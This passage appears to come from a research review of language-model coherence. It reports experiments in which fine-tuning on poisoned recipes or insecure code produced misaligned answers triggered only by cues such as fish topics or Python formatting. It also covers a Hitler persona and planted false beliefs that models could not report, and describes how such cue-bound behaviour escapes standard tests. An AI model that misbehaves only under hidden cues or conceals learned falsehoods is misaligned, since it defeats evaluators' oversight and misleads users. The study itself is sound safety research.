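The results differ when good examples accompany the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20 per cent were fish recipes that contained something poisonous, and the rest were harmless and had no fish. They then asked the model general questions in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea.

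| Question | Misaligned answers, general version | Misaligned answers, fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The model had learned from the harmless recipes where not to misbehave. But that boundary depended on topic, and within it the model still misbehaved on much more than recipes.

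They found the same thing when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python. Without it, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent in GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent in GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. With the cue, the rates were 25 and 43 per cent at that mixture, and still 22 and 31 per cent when only 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code.

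So a small share of good examples confined the misbehaviour, but even a large share did not remove it. Good examples worked better when they came after the bad ones. GPT-4o first trained only on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. With the cue, it then gave misaligned answers just 0.41 per cent of the time, which was about ten times the rate without the cue but far lower than the rate after mixed training.

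Of the models discussed here, these come closest to having the kind of fragment that Egan recommends, because they misbehave only in some conversations. But the subject or format of the conversation determines when they misbehave, so the damage is limited only as long as users do not ask about fishing or want their answers formatted as code.

### Instructions that limit what carries over

Researchers can also create a boundary on purpose, without giving the model any good examples. In inoculation prompting, they pair every bad training example with an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour or makes it seem reasonable. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. For models trained on insecure code, this greatly reduced emergent misalignment in ordinary tests.

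The models had still learned the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling the model it was evil brought the behaviour back fairly easily. Telling the model that it wrote insecure code, or that it wrote secure code, also had some effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that even instructions to be honest or to seek the truth could trigger misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

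The boundary of such a fragment can be hard to predict. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten versions with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of them used the name at most 1 per cent of the time without that instruction, but almost always with it. They also often used it when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

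Results varied a lot between versions, and a differently worded instruction gave a much tighter boundary. The triggers seem to have depended more on shared words and format than on what the instructions meant. A person who held a belief only in one role would not normally take up that role when told to avoid it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the instruction draws out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. This makes sense if the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. When bad answers are already likely after the instruction, training on them should do little to change how the model behaves elsewhere.

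Dubiński and colleagues tested a related idea by training GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, always with an instruction to do so. Some versions learned from wrong answers written by GPT-4.1, and others from wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B, which would be less predictable to GPT-4.1. When the training instruction was present, the versions trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for those trained on Qwen3-32B's. Learning from its own answers did not protect Qwen3-32B in a similar test. But when the researchers varied how probable the training answers were for Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1, less probable answers led to more misalignment when the instruction was present.

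### What decided how far an error spread

Two conditions seem to explain much of the difference between the errors that spread and those that stayed local. The first is whether spreading the error would make the model worse at predicting other training examples. The harmless recipes and ordinary conversations had this effect, and the misbehaviour became limited to prompts containing a cue. In the Sheeran experiment, every marked document contained the warning, but no other documents required the model to predict who really won the race, so using the false result everywhere did not make its predictions worse. This is what we should expect if training keeps an error local only when its spread would make the training examples harder to predict.

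How far an error spreads also depends on how much the model has to change to predict the new text. Surprising words leaked more than predictable ones, and less of the bad behaviour carried over when an instruction already produced it. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a description of the false world and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed any of the claims.

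Surprise cannot be the whole explanation, though. The longer warnings on their documents also summarised the false world, which should have made the rest of each document easier to predict, yet the model still came to believe the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend gave the model a role it could attach what it learned to, whereas a warning did not. The instruction seems to work fully only in a conversation, because the same kind of instruction gave the model only partial protection when placed above ordinary documents.

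Training can produce something that works like Egan's quarantine when the error comes with a usable cue and the rest of the training text rewards a different response. Neither condition depends directly on whether a text is true. Training on harmless recipes would have confined an unusual but safe way of cooking fish just as well, and a surprising truth can spread as easily as a surprising falsehood. For the plausible falsehoods in these experiments, both conditions were usually met only when researchers arranged it.

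### Errors that tests miss

When an error is confined to a fragment that most conversations don't use, most tests won't detect it either. The model that had learned the poisonous fish recipes did as well on TruthfulQA as the original GPT-4o and gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that it was safe.

Slocum and colleagues found that this can also affect what a model reports about itself. To stop their models from bringing up planted claims at odd moments, they began each training document with a special marker that they did not train the models to predict. The models still believed the claims and used them when relevant, but when asked what false information they had recently learned, they could almost never identify it. Some models trained with neither the marker nor the web pages could.

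A tester who knows about the recipes can easily choose a test about fishing. The choice is much harder when the bad examples are a tiny part of a huge collection of text that nobody has read in full. Dubiński and colleagues point out that harmful examples in real training are normally diluted in this way, and that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. They still think these methods may be worth using, because the methods often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But testers would need to include the formats, subjects and instructions that appeared alongside the bad examples, and some of the cues in these experiments would have been hard to guess even for someone who had the training data.

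## Are more capable models more coherent?

If a model stores some facts twice, or misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain cue, its answer in one context can be a poor guide to what it does in another. Greater capability might remove this problem, but that depends on what "coherence" means, and researchers have used the word for several different measurements.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number representing how strongly a model believes a claim can predict both what the model says and what it chooses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment had the higher average result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts,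 three asking how likely the claim was and 13 asking for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one version, the instruction was to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model could accept a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best result on average should say yes in all three versions when the chance of disease is above 20 per cent, and no when it is below.

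### One number behind sixteen answers

Nobody can observe a model's degree of belief, so Smolin and Wilder estimated it from the answers. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where *z* is the inferred belief, between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, estimated from other cases. Because *b* must be positive, a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. The two numbers together fix a threshold, the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *b* alone determines how sharply the model switches there. If the threshold is 20 per cent and the belief is 25 per cent, a model with a *b* of 2 says yes 64 per cent of the time, and one with a *b* of 10 says yes 95 per cent of the time.

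To test the idea, they hid all of a model's decisions about a new case, inferred *z* from its three probability answers, and predicted the decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. In the best models, a single numerical estimate of the probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

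The predictions also carried over to new wordings. Smolin and Wilder fitted their equation to two areas and two of the three versions of the problem, then applied it to the remaining version in the remaining area. It still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation for the most capable models, but its accuracy dropped considerably for weaker ones. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds they compared, showed little of this difference.

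### Conflicting answers from one belief

Suppose a weaker model estimates the chance of disease at 25 per cent, and its threshold is 20 per cent for recommending screening but 40 per cent for betting on disease. It will usually recommend screening and refuse the bet. These choices conflict because the two problems are equivalent, but both come from the same estimate.

Smolin and Wilder think some of the conflicts in weaker models are like this. The models' answers to every version rose and fell with one inferred belief, but the wording changed the point at which they switched from no to yes. Adding a second hidden variable barely improved the predictions for any of the nine models. In terms of the access table, the same information was available for both choices, but the model applied a different rule to it each time. This would be a failure of coherence without fragmentation, though it may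 not be a failure at all, since a cautious person might also demand better odds before betting.

These results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge. Every prompt about a given patient contained the same medical profile, so the experiment shows that capable models draw much the same conclusion from evidence in the prompt however the question is asked. A model could pass this test and still be unable to name a celebrity from the names of her parents. The belief is also inferred only from behaviour, since nobody looked for it in the models' internal activity.

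### Does a belief belong to the model or the conversation?

Models that reason in writing may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so the belief did not belong entirely to the model.

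A model's answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict its decisions after another, though usually less well than answers from the same conversation did. So a model's weights lead it to similar beliefs across conversations, and each conversation then shifts those beliefs differently. A single estimate is one of several conclusions the model might have reached.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

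Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the consistency of preferences. They used 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each event, meaning a number for how much the model values it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

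Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two averages are the same. Preferences count as coherent if these numbers predict the model's choices well.

The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. When questions allowed a free answer, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, though this share also rose with capability.

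The method is lenient because it presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. It also forces the model to choose even when it may have no preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers added a neutral option to a similar comparison of lives in different countries, GPT-4o chose it every time. The paper also describes work by Ajayi and colleagues (2026), who found that models at every level of capability often preferred A to B but failed to prefer an improved version of A to B.

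The strength of a model's preferences can also depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across contexts, but exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model would give up for another, changed by large factors.

### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models go wrong in the same way each time. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question and split a model's error into two parts:

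error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that typical one. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its typical answer is always right and its mistakes are random departures from it.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer half was more scattered than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably be erratic and serve no stable goal.

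A forum critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's score is a share and so doesn't measure how much a model errs. A model that almost never errs could score close to 1, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score close to 0. The critique also calls the results on model size mixed at best. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the paper measured.

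Graham and colleagues found another problem. In the main multiple-choice tests, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model and a large model each answer ten questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to four questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. The large model makes five mistakes, each on a different question.

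| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 52 | 5 |
| Answers that differ from the model's usual one | 12 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 23% | 100% |

The large model changes its answer less than half as often as the small model, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. This is because it doesn't make the systematic mistakes that kept the small model's error-incoherence low.

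This may explain the original trend. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data Hägele and colleagues had released for three model families, using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of one test, all four measures improved from the smallest model to the largest in every family, even where error-incoherence rose. The original measurements can still be correct, but they describe the mistakes a model still makes. A model can contradict itself less often while a larger share of its remaining mistakes is random.

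### Three measures that can come apart

| | What counts as coherent | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | One inferred belief predicts estimates and decisions | More coherent |
| Mazeika and colleagues | One ranking predicts choices between pairs | More coherent |
| Hägele and colleagues | Mistakes are the same each time | More coherent on easy questions, level or less coherent on the hardest |

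A model can do well on one measure of coherence and badly on another. If its beliefs follow the evidence closely, most of its mistakes will come in close cases, where chance determines the decision. One belief would then predict its behaviour well, but nearly all its error would be random. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F makes the same mistake every time, and may also act on that belief consistently. Neither the regular error nor the consistent action establishes whether the model has stable preferences.

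Random variation also differs from fragmentation. A fragmented believer's answers could be steady within each context and still conflict between contexts. Error-incoherence compares answers to the same question, so it would not detect these conflicts.

In the newest results, Graham and colleagues asked 16 ordinary chat models and some fine-tuned ones 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain a contradiction. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The ordinary models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4.

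That version had also become worse at arithmetic, which might account for some of its contradictions. But other fine-tuned versions contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did without getting worse at arithmetic, so a model can become less coherent while remaining just as capable. When Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three framings each, most of the conflict in the fine-tuned models appeared within a single framing. These contradictions were mostly noise, whereas contradictions between fragments would depend on the circumstances.

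Framing still affects models' answers in some settings. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. The models chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent under the other. These figures are averages over 11 families of models, so they do not show how the strongest models behaved. Unlike a question about whether a patient is ill, such a dilemma also has no agreed right answer that could keep a model's choice the same under both descriptions.

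### Would incoherence cost an agent too much to last?

A more general argument is that capable agents will become coherent because incoherent ones end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it likes better. If it starts with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then for a banana, and then for an apple. It has an apple again but is three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

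Conflicting beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose an agent thinks at work that a claim is 70 per cent likely, and at home that it is 40 per cent likely. It will pay 65p at work for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and sell an identical ticket at home for 45p. Whether or not the claim is true, the two tickets cancel out and the agent has lost 20p.

An agent that understands what is happening has a reason to repair its preferences or beliefs. Training and competition may also eliminate agents that keep losing. On this argument, the remaining agents will behave as if they had one set of probabilities and one ranking of outcomes.

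The best reply is that such losses are bad, but an agent can avoid them without being coherent. An agent that sees all three swaps coming can decline the first and keep its apple. Philosophers have devised series of offers that exploit some agents that look ahead, but an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can avoid those losses too, even though its preferences remain circular. The argument therefore supports the prediction that capable agents will be hard to exploit, which is weaker than the prediction that they will be coherent.

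The pressure toward coherence also exists only where incoherence causes losses. If a fragmented agent never needs two of its fragments for the same decision, and nobody can combine the results of its separate decisions, then the contradiction between the fragments does it no harm. It may still be harmed by a false belief, but so would a unified agent with that belief. Lewis could walk around Princeton for years with two maps, but he would have had trouble drawing a plan of the land between the street and the railway, because that would have required both maps at once. The agent that buys and sells tickets has the same trouble, because its two bargains pay into one account and so amount to a single decision made in two places.

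Something similar could happen to language models that trade on people's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined the numerical judgments six models made about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. The inconsistencies were large and persistent, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. If a seller discovered which descriptions raised a model's estimate of what its user would pay, the seller could profit from them repeatedly.

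Longer tasks should bring more of a model's information together in one plan, and so expose more contradictions to whoever is training it. If so, the argument from exploitation predicts that models will become coherent within a task sooner than across unrelated conversations.

### What the arguments for fragmentation imply

Cherniak's argument from the effort of updating beliefs gets weaker as resources grow, but it still applies because even a much faster mind could not check every combination of its beliefs. We should therefore expect more capable models to become consistent first on small, closed problems.

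Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on such problems, using the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 60 per cent chance of being careful, and that careful sources are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent. The chance that its report is right must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 per cent. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. A model that gave the first three figures but put the chance of a correct report at 80 per cent would have a gap of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, close to the average for Claude Haiku 5.5.

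GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, with average gaps equivalent to 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Most models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated every number. The gaps were largest when a model had to form its own estimates from verbal descriptions and combine several linked claims. This fits the idea that coherence gets harder as more beliefs have to agree.

Extra computation did not reliably help, however. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was still consistently wrong about a few items. A model's answers also did not become more coherent when it happened to reason longer about the same question. This limits how well the results can test Cherniak's argument, because models differ in training as well as in resources, and the better ones may use each step more effectively.

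Egan's argument from error containment weakens only as a mind's sources and checks improve, and a more capable model does not automatically have better sources. Narrow fine-tuning led versions of GPT-4.1 into contradictions even though they had all the original's ability to draw on. Graham and colleagues tried adding an equal number of harmless examples to the training data of two models, and this restored normal consistency in both. The added examples improved what the models learned from without making them more capable.

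Contradictions themselves may provide better checks. In all seven models that Potash tested, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A model could therefore treat a conflict among its own answers as a warning, although the conflict wouldn't show which answer was wrong. On items with large gaps, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the answer built up from its parts was worse for Claude Haiku 5.5. Training a model only to make the two answers agree could remove the warning without correcting the error.

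More coherence is not always an improvement. If a false claim has spread through everything a model says and does, one inferred belief will predict its behaviour very well, and the model will score high on coherence. Quarantining the claim, as Egan recommends, would lower that score.

Neither argument implies that a model needs unified storage to give coherent answers. Finding that one number predicts 16 answers does not show that a model stores the information in one place, because duplicate records like those in Howe and Wingate's artificial-language models could support the same estimates and decisions. A model can also make conflicting choices from what looks like one belief, as the weaker models did.

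### From an answer in one context to behaviour in another

A model's answer in one context is a better guide to its behavior in another when the two contexts are similar. If the evidence is the same and only the form of the question changes, a capable model's stated probability is a good guide to its decisions. It is a better guide within the same conversation than in a new one.

Stated preferences are much weaker evidence of effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had orderly preferences. A ranking fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The texts were paired, with one written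 for an outcome near the top of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome near the bottom.

Blinded judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models did have room to improve, because telling them directly how important it was to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. So the detailed rankings guided the choice between A and B but did not detectably affect the quality of the writing.

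This could reassure a developer, since a model that ranks some nationalities above others may not work harder for the ones it favours. But it also means that acceptable stated preferences are weak evidence of acceptable conduct. Zhou and Ackerman tested only one way that preferences might affect behaviour, and a model with tools and money to spend might act on its ranking in ways that essay quality would not reveal.

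More capable models still need to be tested in the setting where they will be used, because some misbehaviour, like that of the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, appears only with the right cue. To find out what a model will do as a purchasing agent, an evaluator should give it that role, with the tools and instructions it would have on the job, and repeat the test in fresh conversations.
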